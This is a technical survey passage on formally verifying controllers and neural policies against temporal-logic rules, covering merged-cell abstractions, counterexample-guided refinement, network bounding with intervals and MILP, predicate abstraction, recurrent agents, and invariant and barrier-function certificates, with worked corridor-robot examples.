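A robot starts at 0 m in a corridor. At each step it moves right by 0.5 to 1 m, depending on the floor, until it reaches or passes 8 m. Then it stops permanently. An engineer divides the corridor into five cells of 2 m, each including its left end but not its right: 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10. In the merged model, each of the first four cells has an arrow to itself and one to the next cell. The last cell has an arrow only to itself.

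| Formula, with x the position in metres | True of every run from 0 | True in the merged model |
|---|---|---|
| G(x below 10) | yes | yes |
| G(x below 9) | yes | no |
| X(x below 2) | yes | no |
| X X X X(x at least 2) | yes | no |
| F(x at least 8) | yes | no |

When "always" applies to a label, a false alarm can arise only because the merged model reaches a cell containing a forbidden state that no run reaches. For example, the robot is below 8 m before its last move, so it stops below 9 m, but the last cell extends to 10 m, so the verifier rejects G(x below 9). Splitting this cell at 9 m removes the false alarm, because no other cell then has an arrow to the part beyond 9 m. Weak until and release on labels behave similarly, since a finite path can violate either.

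"Next" fails because the merged model does not record how far the robot has moved within a cell. From 0 m, the robot is certainly below 2 m after one step and at or beyond 2 m after four. But the arrows of the first cell allow it to leave at the first step or to stay for four steps. The loss is limited, since many rules do not mention single steps. Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik, in *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking*, point out that giving up the next operator allows smaller abstractions.

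An "eventually" property can hold on every real run and still fail in the merged model, because of self-loops. Every run reaches 8 m within sixteen steps and spends at most four steps in any cell before the goal, yet the merged model contains a path that stays in the first cell forever. The self-loop on that cell represents a real step, since a robot at 0 m is still in the cell after its next step, but no real run repeats it forever. "Until" properties can fail for the same reason, because p U q requires F q.

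Smaller cells can help, but a merged model with N cells outside the goal can prove that every run reaches the goal only if every run does so within N steps. A slower run has at least N + 1 states outside the goal, so two of them lie in the same cell, and the steps between them form a cycle in the merged model that avoids the goal. A corridor robot that always moves 0.5 m takes sixteen steps to reach the goal, so the engineer needs at least sixteen cells outside it, whatever their shape.

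For some systems, no finite number of merged states is enough. Suppose a robot starts less than 1 m from a wall, without touching it, and doubles its distance from the wall at each step until it is at least 1 m away. Every run gets there, but the closer the robot starts to the wall, the more steps it takes, and the number of steps has no upper bound. No finite merged model can prove that the robot always gets there unless the engineer adds information from outside the model, such as a ranking function (a quantity that keeps falling until the robot reaches its goal).

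Proving that something is possible requires different arrows. For the proof to be sound, the engineer may draw an arrow from c to d only if every state in c has a successor in d. In the corridor, this leaves the first cell with no arrows, because a robot at 0 m can only stay in the cell and a robot at 1.9 m can only leave it. The verifier therefore cannot prove EF(x at least 8) from these arrows, although every run reaches the goal. *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (2004) shows that this kind of failure is inherent in the frameworks of its time, and proposes models in which the verifier can replace a cell with a set of more precise ones during the proof.

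### Splitting cells where a counterexample fails

An engineer rarely knows in advance where the cells need to be small. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, use the false alarms to find out. For cells whose states all have the same labels, their method works as follows:

1. Build the merged model and check the formula. If it is true, stop, because it is also true of the closed loop.
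2. Otherwise, take the violating path of cells and replay it on concrete states. Start with the initial states in the first cell. At each step, compute all successors of the current set and keep those in the next cell of the path.
3. If some states are left at the end, a real execution follows the path. Report it as a violation.
4. If the set becomes empty, the path is spurious. Split the last cell in which the replay still had states, and return to the first step.

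In one of their examples, twelve numbered states form the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}, and the model checker reports a path through all four. Replaying that path on the concrete states reaches {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {9} and then the empty set. State 9 is a dead end, since a run can reach it but cannot continue from it to the fourth cell. The arrow from the third cell to the fourth comes from state 7, which the replay never reaches. To remove the spurious path, a split of the third cell has to separate 7 from 9.

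State 8 is neither a dead end nor a source of the arrow, so it can be grouped with either. A large cell may contain many such states, and how they are grouped affects the size of the model. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They therefore use a faster method that may produce more cells than necessary.

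A violation of a liveness property ends in a loop, and checking it takes more care because one loop of cells may correspond to concrete loops of several lengths. In a finite system, if the smallest cell in the loop has m states, the verifier only has to replay the loop m + 1 times. A run that completes all the replays has visited that cell m + 1 times, so it has repeated a state and can repeat the cycle forever.

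Their traffic light changes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the rule is AG AF red. If an engineer merges green and yellow into one cell, "go", the model has a path that stays in "go" forever. This cell has two states, so the verifier replays the loop three times. The concrete states it can reach at each step are {red}, {green}, {yellow} and then none, because yellow leads only to red. Yellow is therefore the dead end, and the arrow from "go" to itself comes from green. Separating green from yellow gives back the original traffic light, which satisfies the rule.

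The corridor robot shows how many rounds such a method may take. The first counterexample to F(x at least 8) stays in the first cell forever. The replay starts at {0} and reaches the positions from 0.5 to 1 m, then from 1 to 2 m, then from 1.5 to 2 m. From there every step leaves the cell, so the verifier splits the cell at 1.5 m. The left part still has a self-loop, which the verifier removes with further splits at 1 m and 0.5 m. If it treats the cells from left to right in this way, it makes twelve splits and ends with sixteen half-metre cells before the goal. These have no self-loops, and fewer cells could not have worked.

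Removing one spurious path can leave others. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) notes that a refined model may still have paths of a different length to an error state. The rounds must end in a finite system, because each one splits a cell, but they may never end in a continuous system, as the robot at the wall shows. Clarke and colleagues tried the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements), which two other model checkers had failed to verify. Their program found a subtle error in the design and needed three refinements to verify it.

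### Removing self-loops directly

Sixteen cells seem like a lot for proving that a robot leaves each 2 m stretch of corridor. Peper and colleagues instead delete a cell's self-loop once they have certified that every run leaves it. The verifier starts with the whole cell, computes where its states can be after one step, and keeps only the part that is still inside. It then repeats this with what is left. For the first corridor cell, the remaining parts are 0.5–2 m, 1–2 m, 1.5–2 m and then nothing, so no run stays for more than four steps. After the verifier deletes all four self-loops before the goal, every path leads to the last cell, and the original five cells are enough to prove F(x at least 8).

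The deleted arrow represented real steps, so the earlier proof about matching paths no longer applies directly, but it still works if we count consecutive steps in a cell whose arrow was deleted as one step. Since no run stays in such a cell forever, this shortens each stay but leaves the order of the cells unchanged, so an LTL formula without "next" has the same truth value before and after.

Deleting loops can make a proof unsound if the formula contains "next". In the new model, X(x at least 2) is true at the first cell, yet a robot at 0 m is still below 2 m after one step. Peper and colleagues allow "next" in their specification language and do not exclude it when they delete loops, so an engineer who follows their workflow must check that the formula doesn't contain it. Their case studies use only "until" and "eventually".

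Their workflow starts with a uniform grid and offers three ways to find the arrows:

- The box method computes where a cell's states go in one step, puts a box around the result and draws an arrow to every cell that the box touches.
- The polytope method replaces the box with a tighter shape, which produces fewer spurious arrows but takes longer.
- The sampling method draws random states, simulates one step from each and records the arrows it sees.

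The engineer then removes spurious behaviour and checks the formula with its must and may labels.

They tested this on three systems. The first is a stable linear system that must come within 2 units of its resting point without leaving a square. The second is Mountain Car, a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which a neural network trained over 5,000 episodes drives an underpowered car up a hill. The third is a unicycle with a hand-designed controller, which must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. The first two systems each use a grid of 10,000 cells, and the unicycle uses one of 216,000. All three systems are deterministic, so any branching in the merged models comes from the merging.

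A separate, much finer reachability analysis identified the cells that satisfy the rule. The table shows for how many of them the verifier could prove this, before and after removing self-loops.

| System | Box | Polytope | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.1% → 93.1% | 94.1% → 94.1% | 94.2% → 94.2% |
| Mountain Car | 83.6% → 89.5% | 89.1% → 89.8% | 90.0% → 93.3% |
| Unicycle | 19.2% → 19.6% | 19.5% → 40.1% | 24.0% → 63.0% |

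A few self-loops can do a lot of damage. In the sampled unicycle model, only about one cell in a thousand had one, but a loop defeats "until" at every cell with a path to it. In the linear system, most loops probably lie near the resting point. This point is inside the goal region, where staying forever is harmless. (For the unicycle, Peper and colleagues also report slightly higher starting values elsewhere, such as 21.7% for the box method, without explaining the difference.)

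The best figures come from sampling, which gives the weakest guarantee. With 99% confidence, the arrows that sampling missed have a total probability below 1% for a state picked uniformly at random. Peper and colleagues correctly infer that the model contains every arrow with a probability of at least 1%, but no arrow here is that likely. An arrow cannot be more likely than the cell it starts from, and even the coarser grids have 10,000 equal cells, each with a probability of 0.01%. One missing arrow is enough to hide a collision. Such a mistake would not show up in the figures, because they count only the cells that truly satisfy the rule and not those that the verifier wrongly accepts.

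Mountain Car raises a further problem for the box and polytope methods. The network chooses among three actions and can choose different ones at different states in the same cell. To be sound, the box has to cover the results of every action the network takes anywhere in the cell, so the engineer has to bound the network's choice of action as well as the car's motion.

Peper and colleagues also tried counterexample-guided refinement. On Mountain Car, refining 400 cells into about 6,500 raised the proved share from 8.1% to 43.0% with the box method. Building the refined model took 77 minutes, whereas the uniform grid of 10,000 cells took less than a second to build and gave a proved share of 83.6%. On the linear system, refinement raised the share only from 93.1% to 94.5%.

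On the unicycle, refinement with boxes lowered the share of proved cells from 9.4% to 4.5%. Part of this drop may come from counting cells instead of measuring their volume, since splitting an unproved cell increases the total number of cells. Peper and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to the many self-loops in the coarse unicycle model, which are hard to eliminate through refinement.

### Sets that overlap

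A partition assigns each state to exactly one cell. Abstract interpretation also allows overlapping sets, which give the verifier more ways to describe the states a computation has reached. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues) makes it possible to use such sets with temporal formulas by turning each ACTL formula into a small program. The program takes a set of states and returns exactly the states in that set where the formula is false.

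For AG(not collision), the program stores the starting state, takes any number of steps, and returns the starting state if any state it reaches has a collision. For AF dock, it searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without having docked. An existing program analyser can then run either program on approximate sets. If even the approximate result is empty, the formula is true at every state in the given set.

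A nonempty result may be a false alarm. We saw that requiring exactness for every set of executions forces the verifier to work with the executions themselves. Baldan and colleagues require it only for the sets that arise during the check. Let f be one operation of the program, such as "take one step", and let S be its input set. Let S⁺ be the smallest set in the verifier's collection that contains S. The analysis is locally complete at S if f(S) and f(S⁺) have the same best approximation in the collection. If they don't, the verifier adds a new set to the collection.

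One of their examples has a traffic light and a car that is either stopped or driving. The rule is that whenever the light is green, the car is driving at the next step. The verifier reaches the set {green and stopped, green and driving}, from which the car is always driving one step later. The initial collection does not contain this exact set, so the verifier must use a larger one. The larger set includes a state from which the car may be stopped at the next step, which causes a false alarm. Adding the exact set to the collection, along with its overlap with a set already there, removes the alarm.

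The proof system also keeps a second set of states, Q, which contains only real violations, so the engineer doesn't need to confirm them with a separate replay. A completed proof guarantees that Q is empty exactly when the formula holds at all the initial states. Counterexample-guided splitting resembles the special case in which the available sets come from a partition.

The approach is so far theoretical and has not been tested on large systems. It covers formulas that quantify over all executions, and it requires a finite set of concrete states because the programs detect an infinite run by finding a repeated state. A robot with real-valued positions may never repeat a state. Baldan and colleagues also leave open how to choose the best new set and how to automate the repairs.

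## Methods for verifying neural policies

For a simple hand-written controller, an engineer can often work out the transitions of a merged model from a formula. This is harder for a neural policy because the network may choose different actions at different states in the same cell. The verifier must account for every output the network can produce anywhere in the cell. Running the network at a thousand points in the cell is not enough, because it may choose a different action between them.

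### Bounding a network over a set of inputs

Most of the methods below assume networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum a of its inputs, then outputs max(0, a). It is either off, with output 0, or on, with output a. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, but n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations. Deciding whether any input in a region leads to a forbidden output is NP-hard.

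Hosseini and colleagues give a small example with memory. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1 and may change at every step. Two units compute

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and the output z starts at 0 and then follows

new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z).

Suppose the rule is that z must be at most 2 after three steps.

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation. It passes lower and upper bounds through the network. Here y₁ lies between 0 and 1, and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1 and z can grow by at most 1 per step. The upper bounds on z after one, two and three steps are 1, 2 and 3. The last is above 2, so the method can't prove the rule.

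In fact, z is always 0. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ = x₁ + x₂. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁, and otherwise y₁ − y₂ = −(x₁ + x₂). Neither value can be positive. The interval method combined y₁ = 1, which requires the inputs (0, 1), with y₂ = 0, which requires (0, 0), because it did not track that both units receive the same inputs. A box of possible values can thus contain combinations that never occur, just as a cell can contain states that no run reaches.

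One way to tighten the bounds is to keep them as linear formulas in the inputs. Since x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, y₁ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Subtracting y₂ gives

y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1/2 − (3/2)x₁ − (1/2)x₂ ≤ 1/2.

Now z grows by at most 1/2 per step, so it is at most 1.5 after three steps, which proves the rule. The proof would still fail for the same rule at step five, where the bound is 2.5.

Another way is to split the inputs into smaller boxes and bound each separately. With an n × n grid, the interval method bounds the growth per step by 1/n, which shrinks as n increases but never reaches 0. Splitting on whether the first unit is on or off works better here, because each case is linear and gives the exact answer.

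Exact solvers search through such cases systematically. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which a solver looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, with some of the numbers restricted to integers. Suppose a unit has input a, known to lie between l and u, and output y. The encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

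y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force y = a when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. To check the rule about z, the verifier encodes three steps of the network this way, adds the condition that z exceeds 2, and runs the solver. The solver finds no solution, so the rule holds.

This method is exact but computationally demanding, since every unit needs its own δ at every step. Bounds that are quick to compute can reduce the computation. In the example, they show that the second unit is always on, so it needs no δ. Hosseini and colleagues combine the two methods in this way and call the combination adaptive splitting.

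### Checking a decision and checking an execution

Marzari and colleagues distinguish methods that check a single decision from methods that check behavior over several steps. Single-decision methods are far more common. Only three entries in their comparison of tools cover several steps, and these rely on control-theoretic certificates, such as barrier functions, or on probabilities.

A single-decision check takes a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and determines whether any input in X produces an output in Y. If the verifier uses bounds, it computes a set R that contains all outputs the network can produce on X, and possibly others. There are three possible results:

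- R and Y have no point in common. Then no input in X is unsafe.
- R lies entirely inside Y. Then every input in X is unsafe.
- R lies partly inside Y. Then the check is inconclusive, and the verifier has to tighten the bounds or split X.

The survey's formal definition reports a violation exactly when R lies inside Y, but a proof of safety requires that R and Y not overlap at all. Taking "no violation" as proof of safety would therefore count the third case as safe. In the example above, R for z after three steps is the interval from 0 to 3, and the unsafe outputs are those above 2. R is not inside the unsafe set, so the definition would report no violation even if the network could output 2.5.

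A single-decision check does establish something about executions. Suppose a verifier proves that a memoryless policy never chooses "forward" for any lidar reading in X. Then every execution in every environment satisfies

G(reading in X implies not forward),

because the rule only relates the current reading to the policy's response. This is a trace-level guarantee, but a weak one, since the robot may still slide into the obstacle while turning, or a faulty sensor may give a reading outside X. If the policy has memory, the check must also cover every hidden state that the policy can have at that moment.

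Some tools compute the whole set of inputs that lead to unsafe actions, which helps an engineer decide where to retrain the policy or split a cell. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in the survey, the exact computation took 6,352 seconds. An approximate tool called PREMAP covered 90.8% of the set in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling method reached similar coverage in 0.3 seconds with a 0.06% error. An engineer can use these partial results for debugging but can't assume the remaining inputs are safe, because they include about a tenth of the unsafe ones.

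To check executions, a verifier has to chain many such computations. At each step, it bounds the action, uses the model of the environment to bound the next state, and feeds those bounds back into the network. Any looseness in one step carries over into the next, as with the bound on z, which grew by 1 at every step. Marzari and colleagues report that there are no standard benchmarks for this kind of verification. Each method below was therefore tested on its own examples, so their running times are not directly comparable.

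### Rules with a time limit

In early work, Akintunde and colleagues extended verification from single decisions to branching futures. Their agent is a memoryless ReLU network, and the environment has at most b possible next states for each state and action. They write specifications in a bounded form of CTL. Labels are linear inequalities such as "height above 100", and formulas combine them with "and", "or", AXᵏ (after k steps on every path) and EXᵏ (after k steps on some path).

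The time limit is justified because no algorithm can decide AF p for all such systems, even with a deterministic environment. The proof builds a system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two real numbers store the contents of the machine's tape to the left and right of its reading head, and each step of the system carries out one step of the machine. AF accept is true exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. Each state of this system has only one execution, so AF accept and F accept mean the same thing. Replacing the state-level formula with a trace-level one therefore doesn't make the problem decidable.

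Limiting the number of time steps makes the problem decidable, but it can still be very hard. For the whole bounded language, Akintunde and colleagues place it between the complexity classes PSpace and coNExpTime, so the known upper bound is exponential time even with ideal guessing. Bounded safety is easier, at coNP-complete, because a violation is one starting state and one path of at most k steps, which a solver can check quickly once found.

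The verifier negates the formula and searches for a violation. One version builds a single mixed-integer linear program (MILP) with extra variables for the environment's choices. Another builds a separate, smaller program for each sequence of choices. If the environment has b choices at each step, a rule of the form AXᵏ safe, which requires every execution to be in a safe state after k steps, produces bᵏ programs. The verifier can solve these in parallel and stop as soon as one has a solution, because that solution is a violation.

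They tested both versions on VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot once per second on how to avoid another aircraft. It uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the pilot must not come within 100 feet of its altitude. For an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the verifier proved that the aircraft is outside this band after each of the first six steps. The sixth step required 3⁶ = 729 programs, which took 797 seconds in parallel and 2,174 seconds one after another. The single large program reached the two-hour time limit from step four onwards. For a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the parallel version found a violation at step three in less than two seconds.

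At 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft can be inside the band from step two to step five, but it is always outside again at step six. AX⁶ safe is therefore true even though the aircraft may have been in danger earlier. To show that it stays safe throughout, the verifier must check all six steps.

The method proves state-level statements. When AXᵏ applies to a label, the state-level statement is equivalent to the trace-level one, because "next" translates exactly. Translating an "or" between two temporal formulas can still lose precision, as in the depot example. The MILP adds no imprecision, because it represents the network exactly.

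The more serious limitation in this case study is the model of the pilot. After some advisories, the pilot may choose any acceleration between a quarter and a third of gravity, but the model includes only three values in this range. A successful check therefore does not cover executions with other accelerations.

### Training a policy on cells

A verifier doesn't need to bound a network's output over a cell if the network receives the same input for every state in that cell. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divide the state space into boxes and give the network only the lower and upper bounds of the box containing the current state, both in training and in use. The network then has one action for each box, which the verifier finds by running the network once.

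In the Mountain Car example, suppose the car's position is between 0 and 0.2 and its velocity is between 0 and 0.02. The network receives these four bounds and outputs an acceleration to the right. The verifier then uses the equations of motion to calculate that the next position is between 0.11 and 0.39 and the next velocity is between 0.015 and 0.025. This region touches four cells, so the merged model gets four arrows. To allow for disturbances, the verifier can enlarge the region before drawing the arrows.

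The cost of verification now depends mainly on the number of reachable cells and hardly at all on the size of the network. Jin and colleagues used an existing LTL model checker, Spot, on four control tasks:

| Task | Rule | Cells explored | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | the angle always stays within 90° | 1,100 | 2 s | proved |
| Mountain Car | the car eventually reaches the goal | 1.3 million | 19 min | reported as proved |
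| Cartpole | the cart and pole always stay within their limits | 10 million | 4.1 h | no violation found before the limit |
| Four-car platoon | the cars never collide | 10 million | 6 h | no violation found before the limit |

The original results mark the last two rules as verified, but the search stopped at a preset limit of 10 million cells, so a run that leaves the explored part might still break a rule. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of state dimensions, which is two for Mountain Car, four for Cartpole and seven for the platoon.

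The Mountain Car result depends on whether the program follows the printed pseudocode, which adds an arrow only if it leads to a cell that the search has not visited yet. This would leave out every loop, and a path that loops forever is what violates an "eventually" rule, so a program that followed the pseudocode could wrongly accept such a rule.

The method checks LTL on the merged model, so it proves statements about traces, but it loses precision by merging states into cells. A cell can have several successors even when the policy takes a single action throughout it, because different states in the cell move to different places. This probably explains why the verifier rejected a second pendulum rule, which required that whenever the angle is at most zero, the angular velocity eventually becomes nonnegative. Jin and colleagues attribute the rejection to a successor cell that the real pendulum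 doesn't reach.

Smaller cells reduce this loss, but they also change what the policy can learn. The pendulum policies performed about equally well with all three cell sizes tested, whereas finer cells improved performance in Mountain Car and Cartpole. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) therefore chooses the cells during training. It starts with large cells, trains the policy and checks the policy's rules. If a rule fails, it splits the cells in the counterexample and resumes training. Ordinary counterexample-guided refinement keeps the system fixed, but here each round also changes the policy. A rule that held in one round may fail in the next, so the verifier must recheck every rule each round.

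Trainify uses ACTL instead of LTL. The real system in its setting is deterministic, but the model branches after states are merged, so the state-level check can lose precision beyond what merging already loses.

For both methods, the proof applies to the policy together with the step that converts each state to a cell. If an engineer removes this step and feeds exact states to the network, the proof no longer applies.

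### Drawing cells around conditions

Policy predicate abstraction works with policies trained in the usual way. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann introduced it for neural policies in 2022, and Jain, Cascioli and colleagues extended it to tree ensembles in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. The engineer chooses a list of conditions, called predicates, such as "the robot is less than 2 m from the wall". States that satisfy the same predicates form a cell. Ten predicates give at most 1,024 cells, even if the state space is infinite.

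For each pair of cells and each action, a solver determines whether the first cell contains a state where the policy chooses this action and the action can lead to the second cell. If so, the merged model gets an arrow from the first cell to the second. Unlike ordinary predicate abstraction, which includes every action available in a state, this method includes only those the policy takes. It also avoids the extra arrows that come from putting a box around the successors, because each arrow requires an actual state and an actual step.

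The method checks what the field calls reach-avoid properties. A violation is a path from a start state to an unsafe state that doesn't visit the goal first. In the notation used here, the rule is

goal V (not unsafe),

which requires the agent to be safe up to and including its first visit to the goal. Despite the name, this rule doesn't require the agent to reach the goal. A robot that stands still in a safe place forever satisfies it. Jain and colleagues measure how often their policies reach the goal separately, by simulation.

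The rule applies "release" to labels, so its translation A(goal V not unsafe) is exact and the state-level and trace-level statements agree. Merging is the only source of imprecision. When the verifier finds a spurious path, it adds predicates and tries again.

Jain and colleagues verify policies that are tree ensembles. For each action, several decision trees each give a number, and the policy chooses the action with the highest total. Every branch in a tree compares one variable with a constant, so each leaf covers a box of states. A solver called Veritas uses this structure, but it only accepts conditions that describe boxes, which excludes conditions such as "y − x = 3". The team therefore adds trees that subtract a penalty from the action's total wherever the condition fails. The penalty is large enough that the policy never chooses the action there, so any solution that Veritas finds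 corresponds to one that meets the condition.

Veritas was at least ten times faster than the general solvers Z3 and Gurobi at verifying ensembles trained to imitate neural policies, except on the smallest examples of Blocksworld, a block-stacking task. The ensembles were usually much faster to verify than the neural policies, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases, the verifier proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, while verification of the neural policy reached the twelve-hour limit. In most tasks the ensembles performed about as well as the neural policies, although good ones were sometimes hard to train in Beluga, a logistics task based on an application at Airbus.

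The comparison with nuXmv, a general model checker, was less one-sided. The tool's own version of predicate abstraction ran out of memory on every benchmark, but some of its other methods were faster on certain tasks, particularly when the policy was restricted to currently available actions.

A proof for an ensemble does not apply to the neural policy that the ensemble imitates, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the ensemble. In a task with a small robot called Turtlebot, one neural policy could drive into a wall, while the ensembles trained to imitate it turned away at the last step. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training.

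### LTL for agents with memory

The methods so far require that the policy have no memory or that the cells cover its memory. Hosseini and colleagues (2025) verify recurrent agents, including several acting together, against full LTL. They require the formula to hold on every path from every initial state, so they prove trace-level statements and don't need the translation to ACTL.

For formulas with a time limit, their verifier first propagates bounds through the policy, its memory and the environment. If the bounds are inconclusive, it encodes the whole path as an MILP. They describe both algorithms for a single inequality at a single step, because every bounded LTL formula is a combination of such inequalities. But to prove "X north or X south", the solver must check whether any single path violates both halves, just as a state-level check must consider both halves together. Checking each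 half separately would reject the formula at the depot, although every path satisfies it.

The bound-propagation algorithm also needs a correction because, as printed, it tests an inequality only at the corner of the box where all variables are lowest and the corner where all are highest. On the unit square, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 holds at both corners but fails at (1, 0). A sound test chooses the worst end of each variable's interval separately, based on the sign of its coefficient.

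Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable, so the verifier combines methods that sometimes succeed and otherwise return "unknown":

- To prove F p, it shows that every path reaches p within k steps. To refute G p, it finds a path that violates p within k steps.
- To refute F p, it looks for a lasso, which is a path that returns to an earlier state without having reached p and can therefore repeat the loop forever.
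- To prove G p, it looks for an invariant. It can start with the initial states and add successors until no new states appear. Alternatively, it can start with all conceivable states and apply the step repeatedly until only states with p remain, then check the first few steps from the initial states separately.

The printed lasso algorithm compares sets of states instead of following one path. It reports a violation if the same state can occur at two different times before p has been true. The corridor robot moves between 0.5 and 1 m per step, so it can be at 1 m after one step in one run and after two steps in another. The algorithm would therefore report that the robot may never reach 8 m, although every run gets there. To find a real lasso, the solver must require a single path to visit the state twice, as the definition by Hosseini and colleagues does.

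The tests of "always" used Cart Pole, in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The rule requires the pole's angle and the cart's distance from the centre to stay within limits forever. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the verifier proved the rule for four different angle limits, taking between 5 and 12 seconds each. It refuted all four versions in under three seconds for a policy with one layer of 16 units. With one layer of 32 units, the same total as the first policy, two of the four checks reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds, so the number of units alone doesn't determine how hard a policy is to verify.

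Properties requiring that something eventually happens were harder to verify. The team checked whether a pendulum always swings up to a nearly upright position, searching up to 20 steps ahead. For a policy with two recurrent layers of only 10 units, three of the four checks timed out.

For bounded rules, they compared their method with two earlier ones on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land in wind. The policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the rule limits the craft's tilt after a given number of steps. The table gives the times in seconds for the strictest limit.

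| Steps | Unrolling the network into a larger one without memory | Earlier MILP encoding | MILP with bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

At ten steps, Hosseini and colleagues' method is about 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the earlier encoding. They describe the improvement as an order of magnitude, which is true of the first few steps, where bounds alone are sometimes enough.

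The MILP represents the network exactly but approximates the environments' trigonometric functions with piecewise-linear ones. A proof about the approximation carries over to the original environment only if the model also allows for the approximation error. Otherwise the model may omit some real executions.

In the last experiment, two or four agents had to cover a set of landmarks. The verifier checked, for up to nine steps, whether the first agent keeps returning to a landmark and whether it reaches one and stays there. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. According to the printed formulas and results, the agent reaches a landmark and stays but doesn't keep returning, which is impossible because staying is the stronger property. The two labels are probably swapped, especially since the text introduces the properties in the opposite order.

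Treating the agents as one system matters for rules about a team, because two warehouse robots may each make a move that is safe on its own and still collide when they enter the same aisle. Marzari and colleagues also formulate a version in which the verifier checks each agent separately, but they leave open when this is enough.

These networks are small, and their memory is a short list of numbers that the verifier can include in the state. But describing which hidden states can occur is still difficult. Suppose a robot's memory records whether it has visited a crossing. A box around its possible positions and hidden states may include states in which the robot has never reached the crossing but its memory records a visit. The verifier may then report a violation that no sequence of observations can produce. In 2026, Marzari and colleagues listed this as an open problem, along with the verification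 of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers use operations that are not piecewise linear, so the exact MILP encoding above does not apply to them, and their decisions depend on a history of varying length instead of a hidden state of fixed size.

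## Certificates that turn one-step checks into guarantees about whole executions

Suppose a robot is d metres from a shelf and rolls towards it at v metres per step, where v is a whole number. The policy always brakes, so each step reduces the distance by v and the speed by 1, until the robot stops. A verifier can easily prove that the policy never accelerates. But a robot that starts 7 m away at speed 4 is 3 m away at speed 3 after one step, and it hits the shelf on the next. The proof about the policy's decisions is correct, but it doesn't show which states those decisions lead to.

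A robot that starts at 7 m with speed 3 passes through 4 m and 2 m and stops at 1 m. To prove such a result for executions of any length, a verifier can look for a set of safe states that the robot cannot leave. The set "d above 0" doesn't work, because it includes a robot at 1 m with speed 2, which hits the shelf one step later. The set

d > v(v + 1)/2

does work. The right side is the braking distance v + (v − 1) + … + 1. A braking step takes v off both sides, so the inequality still holds afterwards. It is true at 7 m with speed 3, where the braking distance is 6 m, and false with speed 4, where it is 10 m.

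### Inductive invariants

A set of states I is an inductive invariant for the rule G(safe) if it meets three conditions:

- Start: I contains every initial state.
- Step: every successor of a state in I is also in I.
- Safety: every state in I is safe.

These conditions imply the rule by induction. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be any execution from an initial state. The start condition puts s₀ in I. If sₙ is in I, the step condition puts sₙ₊₁ in I. Every state of the execution is therefore in I, and so is safe by the safety condition. If the verifier also proves that the policy never picks a forbidden action at any state in I, the same induction shows that no execution contains that action.

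For the corridor robot, the set of positions from 0 m up to but not including 9 m is an inductive invariant for G(x below 9). The robot starts at 0 m. From a position below 8 m it moves at most 1 m, so it stays below 9 m. From 8 m onwards it doesn't move. The grid of 2 m cells could not prove this rule because its last cell extended to 10 m, whereas an invariant can end at any position.

If a safety rule of this form is true, an invariant exists, because the set of all reachable states is itself an invariant. The difficulty is finding one with a description simple enough for a solver to check.

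### Barrier functions

A barrier function B describes an invariant by giving each state a real number, negative inside the invariant and zero or positive outside. The three conditions become:

- B(x) < 0 at every initial state x.
- If B(x) < 0, then B(x′) < 0 at every successor x′ of x.
- B(x) ≥ 0 at every unsafe state x.

B(x) = x − 9 meets all three conditions for the corridor, and B(d, v) = v(v + 1)/2 − d meets them for the braking robot. In *Closure Certificates*, Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023) instead count states where B = 0 as inside the invariant. The induction works equally well, but no such continuous function can prove G(x below 9). The robot can stop arbitrarily close to 9 m, so by continuity the invariant would also have to include 9 m, which violates the property.

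Many tools use sum-of-squares programming to search for B among polynomials of a fixed degree. This method proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, but it can't directly handle "if … then" conditions. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) therefore states the step condition as a single inequality, B(x′) ≤ λB(x), for some positive number λ. This inequality ensures that if B(x) is negative, B(x′) is negative too.

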